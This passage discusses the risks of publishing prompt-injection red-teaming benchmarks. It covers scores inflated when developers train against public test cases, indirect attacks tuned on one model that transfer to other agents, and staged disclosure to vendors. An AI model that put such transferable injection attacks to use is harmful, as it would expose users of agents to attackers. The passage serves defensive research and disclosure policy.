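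Test cases also lose value once they are public, because developers can train a model or adjust a filter to block them. The score then improves even if the assistant remains weak against new attacks. Private test items, such as Gray Swan's, avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check whether a judge is accurate or the attacks are realistic.

Publication can also help attackers directly. DTap's attacks were tuned on GPT-5.1, yet 17.7% to 55.7% of the indirect ones worked on the other agents without changes. Someone who copied such an attack from a public collection would not need the skill or money that went into finding it. Chen and colleagues still released their platform as open source, which lets defenders reproduce the tests and find errors in them.

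Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing the design, the scoring program and harmless versions of the instructions, while giving the working attacks to the vendor first. Others can then check the method and run similar tests. But an attack won't stay secret for long if the description is detailed, and users remain exposed if the vendor doesn't reply, as happened with ChatGPT for Google Sheets.
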